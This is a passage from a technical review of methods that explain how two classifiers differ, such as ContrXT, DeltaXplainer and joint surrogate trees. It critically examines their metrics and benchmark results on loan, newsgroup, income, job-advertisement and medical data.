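The A-only and B-only regions for the loan models each contain four kinds of applicant. But ContrXT lists two added rules, one deleted rule and one unchanged rule, which suggests that the update granted more loans than it took away. The sample code in the thesis makes this imbalance between added and deleted rules worse, because it counts paths without dropping any variables.

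| What is counted | Added | Deleted | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of applicant | 4 (40%) | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) |
| Rules after dropping variables | 2 (50%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| All paths, variables in the order a, b, c, d | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) | 1 (20%) |
| All paths, variables in the order b, c, a, d | 2 (50%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

The last two rows describe the same models and differ only in the order of the tests. The number of paths therefore depends partly on this order, which does not affect the models' outputs.

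With more features, the counts can be far more misleading, because short paths cover many more inputs than long ones. If there are ten features, one deleted path with two conditions covers 256 kinds of input, while ten added paths that each fix all ten features cover only ten. If no input is accepted by both models, Add is 10/11, or 0.91, even though the update mostly removes approvals.

The indicators also leave out cases that both models reject. Suppose two models each accept 5% of cases, with no overlap. The Still indicator is then 0, even though the models agree on 90% of cases.

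Counting the real records that match each rule would help with all of this. ContrXT has a function that takes a rule and returns the number of matching records in each dataset, along with a few examples. Seveso suggests using these counts as a check. With the reversed directions corrected, the check is that an added rule should match more records in B's dataset, a deleted rule more in A's, and an unchanged rule about as many in both. But these counts depend on the data, not the models. When both models have the same dataset, as two candidate models usually do, every rule has the same count for both. It would be more informative to run both models on the records that match an added rule and count those that B accepts and A rejects.

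### Newsgroup posts

For the newsgroup posts, model A's data are the 11,314 older posts and model B's are the 7,532 newer ones. To show users which classes changed most, ContrXT divides each class's number of added paths by the largest number for any class, and does the same for deleted paths. It then marks the classes above the 75th percentile on each scale. Of the 20 topics, 11 were below both thresholds, eight were above one and one was above both.

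This is a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but it can't show whether an update changed much. Unless there are ties, five of twenty classes will always be above the 75th percentile for added paths, even if the update hardly changed anything.

For the topic of atheism, the comparison used BERT before and after retraining. Before retraining, the word "keith" counted towards atheism. After retraining it no longer did, but "bill" did in posts that contained neither "atheists" nor "political_atheists". Keith and Bill both posted in the group, Keith more often in the older data and Bill only in the newer data. Both classifiers had apparently learned to recognise an author instead of the subject. The term "political_atheist" was enough on its own for the old model to assign the topic, but not for the retrained one.

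A developer could act on this by removing names from the posts before training. An F1 score would not have revealed the problem, because recognising Bill also works on test posts that he wrote.

The finding needs some care because model A's surrogate learned only from the older posts, none of which were by Bill, so it could not have contained a rule about him however model A handles his posts. The surrogates are also imperfect copies of the BERT models, with an average fidelity of 0.78 for the older posts and 0.83 for the newer. Bill's posts presumably share other features, such as a signature, that BERT might use instead of his name, even though the tree tests for the name. One could settle the matter by deleting "bill" from the posts and checking whether model B's predictions change, and by running model A on the same posts.

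Malandri and colleagues also argue that the indicators offer insights beyond accuracy, because they found no correlation between the two. The documentation of the *ContrXT* package gives correlations with the change in F1 of −0.11 for Add and −0.04 for Del, neither significant. These can't both be right if Add and Del sum to 1, as they did in the original version, because the correlations would then have to be equal and opposite. A missing correlation is also weak support for an indicator, since random numbers would not correlate with F1 either. The rules about Keith and Bill are much better evidence that the method can find something useful.

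### Occupancy and income

On the office data, ContrXT found the two rules about light described earlier. One is unchanged, and the other is added because the night model also counts the room as occupied when the light is in the third quarter. *MERLIN*'s documentation introduces the tool with the same example. Add and Still are both 0.5, and Del is 0. Under the earlier formula, Add would have been 1, making a lowered threshold look like a complete change of logic.

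The rules are also easiest to believe in this case, because the surrogates' fidelity was 0.99 for both models and the rules depend on a single sensor. But the share of the night model's "occupied" answers that are new depends on how many night-time readings fall in the third quarter, so an Add of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of them are new.

Seveso trained 19 candidate models, with different algorithms and settings, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. All were trained on Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people. Seveso then compared all 171 pairs of models. Still, the measure of unchanged rules, ranged from 0.2 to 1.

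| Models compared | Add | Del | Still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive Bayes models with slightly different settings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic regression (A) and naive Bayes (B) | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| A random forest of 50 shallow trees and a support vector machine | Not given | Not given | 0.2 |

The two naive Bayes models differ only in a smoothing parameter (0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other), so one would expect them to behave alike. ContrXT found no rule that one has and the other lacks, which is reassuring because it shows that the method does not report differences between every pair of models.

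Seveso concludes from the low values that models with similar scores may have learned largely different decision functions. That may well be true, but a Still of 0.2 is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Two models that are each right about 75% of people must agree about at least half of them, however low their Still is. Still can be lower than the rate of agreement because it excludes everyone whom both models predict to earn less than $50,000, as most people in the dataset do. Splitting a small disagreement into many narrow paths also lowers Still, as do errors in the surrogates, whose fidelity on Adult was between 0.85 and 0.92 for the five models the thesis lists.

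Seveso doesn't report how many people each pair of models classifies differently, though this would have been easy to count because all 19 models had the same data. The counts would directly test the indicator by showing whether pairs with a low Still disagree more often.

### Job advertisements

ContrXT grew out of a problem in an EU project that classifies online job advertisements by occupation so that policy makers can follow the labour market. Job titles change, so the project has to retrain its classifier from time to time. An apparent change in the labour market might then be caused by the retrained classifier.

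Seveso tested the tool on 100,000 advertisements, half from 2016 and half from 2018, spread evenly over the 50 most common occupations. For systems analysts, the comparison showed that the updated model had started to include business analysts and data scientists, while the term "test analyst" no longer indicated the class. An economist who saw the number of systems analysts rise could use this to ask how much of the rise came from counting data scientists among them. The rules show that the classifier now includes data scientists, but someone who knows the occupations would have to judge whether they belong there.

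ContrXT can also compare two classes by fitting the surrogates only to advertisements from those two. Seveso did this for software developers and systems analysts. In the later model, but not the earlier one, the words "engineer", "developer" or "Java developer" point to a software developer instead of a systems analyst. With only two classes, when the update adds a rule for one class, it deletes that rule for the other, so a user needs to read only one report. However, the rules may not separate software developers from other occupations. For example, "engineer" would do little to distinguish them from civil engineers.

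For this test, Seveso reports that 48% of the occupations were above the 75th percentile for both added and deleted paths, but only about a quarter of them can be above it for either. The thresholds may have come from the newsgroup test, which would make the figure possible, but Seveso doesn't say so.

A later part of the same project used the rules of a single classifier and reported how much of the data they covered. The project prepared spreadsheets with one rule per row, so that labour market experts in eight countries could judge whether each rule suited its occupation instead of checking randomly chosen advertisements one by one. For the United Kingdom, 571 rules correctly covered 83% of 181,230 advertisements in 64 occupations. Coverage in the other countries ranged from 75.5% in Spain to 87.8% in the Czech Republic.

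Each row gives the number of advertisements that match the rule, and the share of those that the classifier put in the occupation. The two most common rules for software developers match the words "developer" and "development" but exclude phrases such as "business development". Together they match a quarter of the advertisements that the classifier labelled as software developers. But the classifier gave that label to only 43.5% of the advertisements that match the first rule and 25.8% of those that match the second. Even a common, sensible-looking rule can therefore be wrong about most of the cases it covers. If ContrXT listed such a rule as added after an update, a reader who saw only the rule's words would have no reason to doubt it.

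Rarer rules were good at exposing mistakes. One rule classifies advertisements with the phrase "senior chef" as jobs for software developers, possibly because Chef is also the name of a program for managing servers. Many of these advertisements were for kitchen work. An expert checking randomly chosen advertisements might never have come across one of them.

The experts had not finished their review when Seveso completed the thesis. The plan was to improve the classifier with their corrections and then use ContrXT to compare the new version with the old one. If the corrections worked, the "senior chef" rule should appear among the deleted rules for software developers.

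## Training a third model to predict where the two disagree

ContrXT's rules can contain the errors of both surrogates. Instead of using surrogates, one can train a decision tree to predict where models A and B disagree. To do this, one runs both models on the same data points, labels each point 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they agree, and trains the tree to predict the label. Every branch that ends in 1 is a difference rule. Haldar and colleagues call this the direct approach. It needs only the two models' outputs, so it works with any pair of classifiers.

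If A and B are trees, a large enough third tree can represent their disagreement exactly. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proves that the leaf intersections where they differ are non-overlapping boxes, and a tree can separate any finite set of boxes from the rest of the input space. Disagreement between other models can be harder to represent. For example, if retraining slightly moves a slanted boundary, the old and new models disagree in a thin slanted strip, and a tree needs many small boxes to approximate it.

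### The four steps of DeltaXplainer

Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, built a tool called DeltaXplainer around this idea. It compares two yes/no classifiers with numeric features, typically a model before and after retraining:

1. Pool the training data of both models.
2. Run both models on every data point, and label the point 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree.
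3. Fit a decision tree to these labels. The user sets only the minimum number of data points in a leaf.
4. Turn each branch that predicts 1 into a rule, merging repeated tests of the same feature. "Over 10, at least 30 and at most 50" becomes "from 30 to 50".

Rida and colleagues tried the tool on artificial loan data in which they had shifted the applicants' age, salary and education level before retraining. With a minimum leaf size of 1%, the tool produced four rules. The first covers applicants with a salary above 170,824.88, an education level above 9.17 and an age of at most 129.62. The age limit appears only because the shift produced impossibly high ages. All four rules require the same very high salary, so they point to the part of the data that the shift changed.

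The first rule covers 199 data points, or 2% of the data. Rida and colleagues describe this as the number of affected samples, but fewer applicants could be affected, because coverage counts every point that satisfies the rule, including any on which the models agree.

### What the minimum leaf size does

A larger minimum leaf size gives fewer and broader rules, but it misses small regions where the two models disagree. With a minimum of 1%, a tree can have at most 100 leaves, and every rule covers at least 1% of the tree's training data.

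In the earlier example with evenly spread incomes and debts, the B-only region is a box with 7.5% of applicants (incomes over 50 and up to 80, debts over 10 and up to 15). With a minimum leaf size of 10%, the tree has to widen the box, for instance by raising the debt limit to about 16.7, and the models then agree on a quarter of the applicants in it. The other two boxes contain 5% each. If either were doubled by adding applicants on whom the models agree, they would disagree on only half of its applicants, which is not a majority, so the tree might drop that box altogether.

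A leaf predicts disagreement only if the models disagree about more than half of its data points. If the minimum leaf size is a share s of the data, a rule can appear only if the models disagree about more than s/2 of the data. With a minimum leaf size of 10%, an empty list of rules doesn't show that the models are equivalent, because they could disagree about 5% of the data.

### Results on electricity prices

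Rida and colleagues also tested the tool on 10,000 records from ELEC2, a dataset on electricity prices. They split the time-ordered records at a random point in the middle third and altered the later part. They trained model A, a random forest of 100 trees, on the earlier part and model B on both parts.

They altered the later records by adding slight noise to some features, shuffling feature values between records, or adding a fixed amount to two or more features. The table gives average results over ten runs with a minimum leaf size of 1%. Precision is the share of predicted disagreements that are real, and recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules predict.

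| Change to the later data | Disagreement between A and B | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | About 5% | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Permutation | About 46% | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Abrupt shift | About 13% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The disagreement rates are not in the published table, but they follow approximately from the other figures. If D is the rate, p the precision and r the recall, the tree misses a share D(1 − r) of all cases and wrongly predicts disagreement on a share Dr(1 − p)/p. Together these make up its errors, so

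D = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − r + r(1 − p)/p)

A tree that always predicts "agree" would be about as accurate as the 0.95 reported for small noise. In 10,000 cases with 500 disagreements, the two rules mark about 240 cases as disagreements, of which 125 are real and 115 are false alarms. They miss the other 375 disagreements, so they make 490 errors. Always predicting "agree" makes 500 errors and finds none of the disagreements.

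This problem gets worse as disagreement gets rarer. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), a paper on testing updates on live traffic, reports that models agree on 80% to 99.9% of cases under realistic updates. At 99.9% agreement, a tree with no rules that always predicts "agree" is 99.9% accurate.

Comparing precision with the disagreement rate is more informative, because that rate is the precision of marking cases at random. For small noise, the rules are ten times as precise as random marking, so they are useful where they apply, although they miss three quarters of the disagreements. For permutation, 30 rules raise precision only from 0.46 to 0.57, which hardly justifies reading them. Only the rules for the abrupt shift are both fairly precise and fairly complete.

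Rida and colleagues say that accuracy is mainly relevant for the abrupt shift, because the two labels are balanced there. Judging by their figures, however, it is the permutation test that has nearly balanced labels.

They also report that raising the minimum leaf size reduces almost all performance measures, but the loss is small for minimums up to 1%. For the abrupt shift, raising the minimum from a single data point to 1% cut the number of rules from 45 to 7.5 and lowered recall only from 0.84 to 0.82. For permutation, the same change cut the rules from about 550 to 30 with no loss of precision or recall. The exception was small noise, where recall fell from 0.39 to 0.25.

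At 10%, the tool found no rules for small noise, and at 25% it found none for the abrupt shift. In both cases, a leaf could have predicted disagreement only if it contained nearly all the disagreements.

A rule that covers 1% of the data is also hard to check. The test set had about 3,000 records, so such a rule would cover about 30, and a measured precision of 0.52 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar problem when comparing two clinical models by patient subgroup: statistical power falls sharply as the subgroups get more specific. That comparison depends on patients' outcomes, which may take years to collect, whereas checking a difference rule only requires running both models on more cases.

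### Which model says yes

An applicant can learn from the rule about high salaries that the two models disagree about her, but not whether retraining gained or lost her a loan, so the rule isn't yet a contrastive statement. Someone who knows model A's decision can infer that model B's is the opposite, but that only helps with one applicant at a time.

A single rule can cover disagreements in both directions. In the example with four yes/no features, the rule "salaried, no guarantor, has savings" covers two kinds of applicant, existing customers and non-customers. The models disagree about both, so the rule has perfect precision, but model A approves only the existing customers and model B approves only the non-customers.

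Training a tree on 0/1 labels doesn't reward it for keeping the two directions of disagreement apart, so the mixed rule isn't just an unlucky choice. In this example, the shortest condition that separates the directions is being an existing customer. But the models disagree about half the kinds of customer and half the kinds of non-customer, so splitting on that condition first doesn't help predict disagreement. A standard tree algorithm would start with salary or savings, and could produce the mixed rule above depending on how it broke ties.

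Using three labels, "only A accepts", "only B accepts" and "agree", fixes this. All disagreements about customers are then labelled "only A accepts", and all those about non-customers "only B accepts". If all sixteen kinds are equally common, whether someone is a customer becomes the best first test, and no rule further down the tree can combine the two types of disagreement.

The extra label splits an already rare class in two, which can hide disagreement. Suppose a leaf contains 30% A-only points, 30% B-only points and 40% on which the models agree. With two labels, the tree predicts disagreement there, but with three it predicts agreement. An alternative is to keep the two-label tree and count both directions in each leaf. For the loan rule, the tool could report how many of the 199 applicants are accepted only by A and how many only by B. A leaf with many of both needs another split.

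Even with directions, a direct tree doesn't show which part of each model's logic causes the difference. This is Haldar and colleagues' main objection. Their jointly trained surrogates also predicted disagreement better than direct trees on average, though not significantly.

### Searching for the region with the most disagreement

A tree is trained to predict the label everywhere, but a user may only want to know where the models differ most. Malioutov, Dash and Wei (2023), in *Heavy Sets with Applications to Interpretable Machine Learning Diagnostics*, search for that region directly. They give every data point a weight, such as the difference between the models' predicted probabilities, and look for one short conjunction of conditions for which the points that satisfy it have the largest total weight. They call this region a heavy set.

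If every weight is zero or more, the heaviest region is the whole dataset. The method therefore limits the region's size or subtracts a penalty from each weight. With 0/1 disagreement labels and a penalty of 0.5, each disagreement adds 0.5 to the total and each agreement subtracts 0.5. A region then has a positive total only if the models disagree on more than half of its points, which is the same condition under which a tree leaf predicts disagreement.

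Finding the best conjunction exactly is NP-hard and practical only for datasets of up to a few thousand points. For larger datasets, Malioutov and colleagues build the conjunction one feature at a time. For each candidate feature, they sort the points by its value and scan them, keeping a running total of their weights that restarts at zero whenever it becomes negative. The best interval is the one with the highest total. They keep the feature that adds the most weight, then repeat the process.

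On simulated data with a known heavy region, this shortcut found regions 8% lighter on average than the exact optimum. Taking the heaviest leaf of a regression tree gave regions 21% lighter, probably because the tree was trained for a different goal.

Heavy sets can also show the direction of the disagreement. If a point counts +1 when only B accepts it, −1 when only A does and 0 otherwise, the heaviest region is one where B accepts more cases than A. Reversing the signs finds a region where A accepts more. The mixed rule "salaried, no guarantor, has savings" would score zero if it covered as many applicants accepted only by A as accepted only by B, so the search would not select it.

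A search through so many possible rules will always find some region that looks unusual. To check whether a result could be due to chance, Malioutov and colleagues shuffle the weights among the data points, search again, and repeat. They used this test to compare a logistic regression with a random forest on electricity data. The rule they found had three conditions and covered 2,760 of 19,237 test points. The average difference in predicted probability was 0.524 for those points and 0.306 overall.

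A standard t-statistic for this region was 32.7, but it treats neighbouring points as independent evidence. Correcting for their similarity reduced it to 9.9, still well above the values from the shuffled searches, most of which were between 3 and 6.

Malioutov and colleagues warn that two powerful models trained on the same data will probably differ in scattered places that no short rule describes, while changes in the data are often easier to describe. The ELEC2 results fit this, since a few rules captured the abrupt shift but 30 rules could not capture the permutation.

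In *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, Xu and Vreeken (2026) present a related method, DiffSub, which learns a conjunction of conditions that defines a subgroup where an outcome differs strongly between two populations. The objective rewards large differences and large subgroups, and penalises differences that other features could explain. They also apply DiffSub to the prediction errors of two models.

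Using it on the models' decisions instead could let opposite changes cancel out. In the mixed example, A and B each approve half of the applicants, so the two sets of decisions look the same even though the models disagree on every applicant. Comparing the models case by case avoids this problem.

### Intervals between data points

Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, look for disagreement near a single case. Their method, Discrepancy Interval Generation, draws lines between nearby training points. If both models accept the point at one end of a line and reject the point at the other, each model changes its answer somewhere along the line. If they change at different places, they disagree in between. The method runs both models at the midpoint, splits the line there and repeats to narrow down where the disagreement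 begins and ends.

For a new case, it returns the nearest such intervals. In a simplified example, the bank's model declines a loan applicant aged 38, and the explanation is that other models of similar accuracy disagree between the ages of 38 and 40. Like DeltaXplainer's rules, these intervals show where models disagree but not what each model predicts.

On five datasets, 83% to 97% of an interval's length, on average, lay where the two models really disagreed. The method was less reliable at predicting whether a new case lay in such a region, with F1 scores from 0.45 to 0.97. It can also miss a pocket of disagreement between two points that both models accept, because it doesn't search the line between such points. With several features, an interval is a slanted line through the data, so its endpoints don't define a rule for every case whose values lie between them.

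### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can also describe the differences without fitting a tree. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) give a language model a sample of cases with both classifiers' outputs and ask it to describe the ranges of feature values where the classifiers diverge. A second language model then reads the description and one classifier's outputs, and tries to predict the other's.

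For pairs of decision trees that disagreed on 20% to 25% of cases, the descriptions allowed up to 80% overall accuracy. But copying the first tree's outputs would give 75% to 80%, so this is again the problem of rare disagreement.

Doda and colleagues also report accuracy separately for cases where the classifiers agree and disagree, which is much more useful. With two classes, accuracy on the disagreements equals recall. On data about blood donors, the best language model's descriptions gave a recall of 0.70, and the other figures imply a precision of about 0.54. When the language model could also read the two trees, recall rose to 0.75 and precision to about 0.78. Current models would probably do better than these 2024 ones, but the leaf-pair method already gives the exact answer for two readable trees.

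## Aligning two surrogates so that their rules can be compared

Intersecting leaves works for two readable trees, but forests and neural networks need surrogates first. Surrogates trained separately can look different even when the models behave alike. Nair and colleagues explain that a slightly different sample of training data can produce rules with a very different structure, and that when features are correlated, rules that use different features can approximate a model about equally well. For example, one surrogate might test salary and the other mortgage size, although both tests pick out nearly the same applicants.

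Surrogate trees have the same problem with thresholds. Haldar and colleagues trained separate trees to imitate a logistic regression and a random forest that predict diabetes. The first tree starts by testing whether a patient's blood glucose is below 133.5, and the second whether it is below 129.5. Patients between the two thresholds go down opposite branches, so otherwise unrelated leaves intersect and add difference rules. For two other pairs of models on the same data, separate trees at most six levels deep gave averages of 216 and 156 difference rules, although the dataset has only 768 patients.

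Two methods deal with this by deliberately making the surrogates similar. Nair and colleagues favor keeping the rules of A's surrogate when they build B's, while Haldar and colleagues grow both surrogates as a single tree for as long as possible. Both methods risk hiding real differences between the models along with the accidental ones.

### Keeping A's rules unless the data oppose them

Nair and colleagues find a rule set for model A with Boolean Rules via Column Generation, an algorithm that searches for the rules that imitate the model with the fewest errors, within a limit on the total number of conditions. A record that the model accepts but no selected rule covers counts as one error. If the model rejects a record, every selected rule that covers it counts as an error, because correcting the mistake would mean removing all of those rules.

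A hundred yes/no conditions allow 161,700 rules with exactly three conditions, and far more longer ones, so the algorithm doesn't list every rule. It goes through these steps:

1. Start with a few candidate rules and find the best combination. Fractions of a rule are allowed at this stage, which makes the problem much easier.
2. Search for a rule outside the candidates that would reduce the total further, and add it to them.
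3. Repeat until no such rule exists.
4. Choose the best combination of whole rules from the candidates.

For model B, Nair and colleagues add a penalty for each of A's rules that the new rule set leaves out, which they call grounding. The algorithm then minimises

errors in imitating B + c × n × (number of A's rules left out)

where n is the number of records and c sets the strength of the penalty. Leaving out one of A's rules therefore costs as much as c × n errors.

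Suppose a bank has 10,000 records and sets c to 0.01, so the penalty is 100 errors. One of A's rules is "salaried and an existing customer", which covers 600 applicants. If B declines 80 of them, keeping the rule adds at most 80 errors, so the algorithm keeps it. If B declines all 600, keeping the rule adds 600 errors, so the algorithm drops it and incurs the penalty of 100.

### How too strong a penalty hides a change

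With c at 0.1, the penalty in this example rises to 1,000 errors. The rule then stays even if B declines all 600 applicants, so it appears unchanged in the comparison. In the earlier loan example, these applicants are the people who lose their loans when the bank switches from A to B.

More generally, keeping a rule can't add more errors than the number of records it covers. A rule that covers less than a share c of the data is therefore kept whatever B predicts, unless the limit on conditions forces its removal. This is hard to detect from overall fidelity. If B's surrogate makes no other mistakes, it still matches B on 94% of the bank's records.

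Nair and colleagues acknowledge that large penalties can preserve rules that are no longer valid, and they have no systematic way of choosing c. Low values did no visible harm in their tests, so it seems sensible to start with a low one.

### Matching the rules of two rule sets

Nair and colleagues pair each rule in the shorter rule set with a different rule in the longer one so that the pairs' total similarity is as high as possible. They measure similarity in two ways. Any rules left over in the longer set have no match.

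Statistical similarity is the number of records that satisfy both rules, divided by the number that satisfy at least one. Semantic similarity compares the rules' conditions. Two conditions score 1 if they are identical, 0.5 if only the value differs, 0.25 if they share only the feature, and 0 if they test different features. The conditions of the two rules are paired to give the highest total score, and the similarity is twice this total divided by the combined number of conditions in the two rules.

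Statistical and semantic similarity can be very different. Nair and colleagues compare the rules "over 26 with a master's degree" and "under 26 with a master's degree". Nobody satisfies both, so their statistical similarity is 0. But the education conditions score 1 and the age conditions 0.25, so their semantic similarity is 2 × 1.25 / 4, or 0.625. The opposite can happen when features are correlated, because rules that share no words can then cover nearly the same people.

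The score for two rule sets is twice the total similarity of the matched rules, divided by the total number of rules in the two sets. This can make similar models look very different. In the earlier income example, model A has two rules and model B has one. If incomes and debts are evenly spread, as before, B's rule matches A's rule "income over 40, debt at most 10" with a statistical similarity of 0.59. The score for the rule sets is then 2 × 0.59 / 3, or 0.39, although the models agree on 82.5% of applicants.

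Even equivalent rule sets can get a low score. For example, the two earlier versions of "a, b and c are not all the same" score only 0.33 if all eight combinations of values are equally common.

Haldar and colleagues also object to matching rules one to one, because such a match may not exist in practice. One broad rule in A might cover the same cases as two narrow rules in B, and one of the narrow rules would then be left unmatched and look new.

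### The test with changed labels

Nair and colleagues tested whether their method can find a known change by introducing one. They trained a model, described it with a rule set, and picked one of the rules at random. They then changed the training labels of records that satisfied this rule and no other, each with a probability between 0.5 and 1. They retrained the model on the altered data and compared the old and new rule sets. The test succeeded if the comparison reported the chosen rule as changed.

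The experiments used seven datasets of 569 to 1.3 million records, with logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The method found the change more often as the probability rose, and almost always at the highest probabilities if c was small enough. With c at 0.1, it missed many more changes because A's rules stayed in B's rule set after the data had stopped supporting them.

A method that reported every rule as changed would also pass this test, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. The changes were also unusually easy to express, since each followed the wording of a rule that the surrogate already had. Nair and colleagues warn that artificial changes may not reflect how models change in practice.

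Grounding made the two rule sets more similar by both measures. Surprisingly, this was generally true even with low penalties. With 569 records and c at 0.0001, the penalty for leaving out a rule is less than a tenth of one error, so it can do little more than break ties. A's rules are also among the candidates from the start, which may explain much of the effect.

Part of the increase could also come from a change of algorithm. The grounded rule sets came from an integer programming solver, while those without grounding came from a lighter version of the rule learner. *Directly Interpretable Supervised Explainers*, part of the documentation of the open-source explanation toolkit AIX360, describes the lighter version as a heuristic search.

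### A low similarity score on the income data

Nair and colleagues also compared two models without artificial changes, both trained on Adult: a random forest with an accuracy of 0.80 and a set of boosted trees with an accuracy of 0.84. The statistical similarity of their rule sets was only 0.44, and two of the boosted model's six rules had a match in the forest's rule set. Nair and colleagues conclude that the models have low similarity and that the boosted trees capture four cases that the forest does not.

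The score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The matching uses every rule in the shorter set, so the forest's surrogate must have had two rules and the boosted model's six. Even two perfect matches would therefore have scored only 2 × 2 / 8, or 0.5. A score of 0.44 means the two matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.88, so nearly all of the apparent difference comes from the four unmatched rules.

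Those four rules may not reflect a difference between the models either. The boosted model's surrogate had a fidelity of 0.94, but the forest's had a fidelity of 0.81, so it mispredicted 19% of the forest's decisions. The forest may well cover some of the four cases that its surrogate leaves out. Given their accuracy, the two models must agree on at least 64% of people. Running both models on the people who satisfy each unmatched rule would show which of the four differences are real.

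### Growing two surrogates as one tree

Haldar and colleagues align trees instead of rule sets. Their joint surrogate tree starts as a single tree that imitates both models, and splits into two separate trees only where the models need different tests. The tree grows as follows:

1. Run both models on the same records, so that each record has a label from A and a label from B.
2. At each node, check whether one of the models already gives every record there the same label, or whether a single split could separate its labels perfectly.
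3. If so, let the tree diverge. From here on, each model has its own subtree with its own splits.
4. Otherwise, choose the one split that leaves the two sets of labels least mixed in total, use it for both models, and repeat.

Growth stops at a maximum depth. Each leaf then takes the most common label among its records, separately for each model.

The difference rules come from intersecting leaves, as with any two trees, but only leaves below the same point of divergence can intersect, so there are far fewer pairs. Two separate trees with 64 leaves each form 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs. If the trees diverge at eight points, and each model has eight leaves below each point, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. Because every leaf belongs to one of the two surrogates, each rule also shows which model accepts and which rejects, unlike the rules of the direct approach.

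Step 2 is a simplified version of a more general condition. Let I_A and I_B measure how mixed each model's labels remain after the best split for that model alone, and let I_AB be the total for both after the best shared split. The tree diverges if

I_A + I_B ≤ α × I_AB

where α is at most 1. Separate splits are always at least as good as a shared one, so with α = 1 the tree diverges at once, which gives two separate surrogates. A smaller α demands a bigger improvement before the tree diverges. For example, if I_A + I_B is 0.50 and I_AB is 0.55, the tree diverges with α = 1 but not with α = 0.8, because 0.50 is more than 0.44. Haldar and colleagues found that results hardly changed for values of α below about 0.5, but the number of rules rose sharply near 1.

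For the diabetes models, the joint tree starts with a shared glucose threshold of 127.5, which replaces the original thresholds of 133.5 and 129.5. It diverges at seven points and gives nine difference rules. The result is much easier to read, but the shared threshold removes the gap between the original two as if it were an accident of training. If the gap is real, the tree can recover it only by testing glucose again further down.

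The depth limit can also hide differences. Suppose 100 applicants reach a shared leaf, and model A approves 80 of them while model B approves 60. Both surrogates then predict approval, so the tree shows no difference. Yet the models could disagree about as many as 60 applicants, if none of the 20 that A declines are among the 40 that B declines.

### The breast cancer tree

Haldar and colleagues show a joint tree of depth three for a logistic regression and a random forest that classify breast tumours. They identify the features only by number, but the numbers fit the standard version of the dataset. In that version, label 0 is malignant and label 1 is benign, the features describe the cell nuclei in a tissue sample, and "worst" in a feature name refers to the largest nuclei.

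The tree first tests whether the worst perimeter is below 116.05, and this test applies to both models. If the perimeter is 116.05 or more, the tree diverges, because the forest calls every one of these tumours malignant. The logistic regression's subtree calls a tumour benign if its worst perimeter is below 118.85 and its worst fractal dimension (a measure of how irregular the outline is) is below 0.1. This gives one difference rule:

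- **Worst perimeter from 116.05 to under 118.85, worst fractal dimension under 0.1:** the logistic regression's surrogate predicts benign, the forest's malignant.

If the perimeter is below 116.05, both models share a second test: whether the worst value for concave points (dents in the outline) is below 0.14. If it is, the tree diverges again, because splitting on the worst area at 960.5 separates the forest's labels perfectly, giving two leaves with different labels. The logistic regression's subtree instead splits on the worst perimeter at 112.05, and both of its leaves remain mixed. Each of these leaves therefore conflicts with exactly one of the forest's, which gives two more rules.

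If the value for concave points is 0.14 or more, the models share a third test and the tree shows no difference. But both leaves below this test are mixed, so the models may still disagree about some of the tumours there.

### Refining the rules

An optional refinement step makes the difference rules more precise. It splits again each mixed leaf that contributes to a rule, then recomputes the rules. In the breast cancer tree, this would split the logistic regression's two mixed leaves below the second divergence. It would not split the two mixed leaves where the tree shows no difference, because they contribute to no rule.

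On average across the 13 datasets of the benchmark described below, one round of refinement raised precision by 11%, lowered recall by 15%, and increased the number of rules from 21 to 29. Making the whole tree one level deeper instead gave 41 rules, with slightly lower precision but better recall.

The effect of refinement varied a lot between datasets. On the mushroom data, it raised precision from 0.81 to 0.95 for one pair of models without lowering recall. For two models with similar accuracy on the Adult data, precision rose from 0.46 to 0.59 but recall fell from 0.16 to 0.12. Haldar and colleagues recommend refinement only where high precision matters most.

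### The benchmark

For each dataset, Haldar and colleagues compared the pair of models with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest, making 26 comparisons in total. They limited all trees to six levels and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

Separate surrogates needed an average of 337 difference rules, and joint trees needed 21. Precision was almost the same (1.6% lower for joint trees, p = 0.27), but recall was 23% lower for joint trees (p = 0.0002), and separate surrogates had the higher recall in 22 of the 26 comparisons. Averaging the published figures gives a recall of 0.52 for separate surrogates and 0.44 for joint trees, so both missed about half of the real disagreements.

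| Models compared | Share on which they disagree | Separate surrogates: precision, recall, rules | Joint tree: precision, recall, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: neural network and boosted trees | 20% | 0.96, 0.88, 70 | 0.96, 0.88, 18 |
| Bank marketing: neural network and boosted trees | 26% | 0.66, 0.75, 264 | 0.70, 0.67, 23 |
| HELOC: nearest neighbours and random forest | 23% | 0.40, 0.23, 373 | 0.40, 0.13, 16 |
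| HELOC: boosted trees and random forest | 17% | 0.30, 0.19, 234 | 0.25, 0.06, 15 |
| Waveform: neural network and random forest | 11% | 0.17, 0.32, 725 | 0.10, 0.02, 9 |

The good result in the first row probably reflects an easy case. The neural network was right about 74.5% of the people in Adult, and 74.7% of the people in Adult earn no more than $50,000, so it seems to have predicted the lower income for nearly everyone. Describing where the two models differ then only requires describing whom the boosted trees put in the higher-income group. In the last row, the joint tree's precision is no better than marking cases at random would give.

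Haldar and colleagues also compared joint trees with the direct approach, on the nine datasets with two classes. They report that joint trees predicted disagreement with a 90% higher F1 score than a direct decision tree. This figure is the average of the percentage gains in the separate comparisons, and about two thirds of it comes from HELOC, where F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.19 for one pair and from 0.02 to 0.10 for the other. The mean F1 was 0.49 for joint trees and 0.43 for direct trees, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.043, against a threshold of 0.025). Joint trees differed significantly in F1 from only one other method, separate surrogates, which scored higher.

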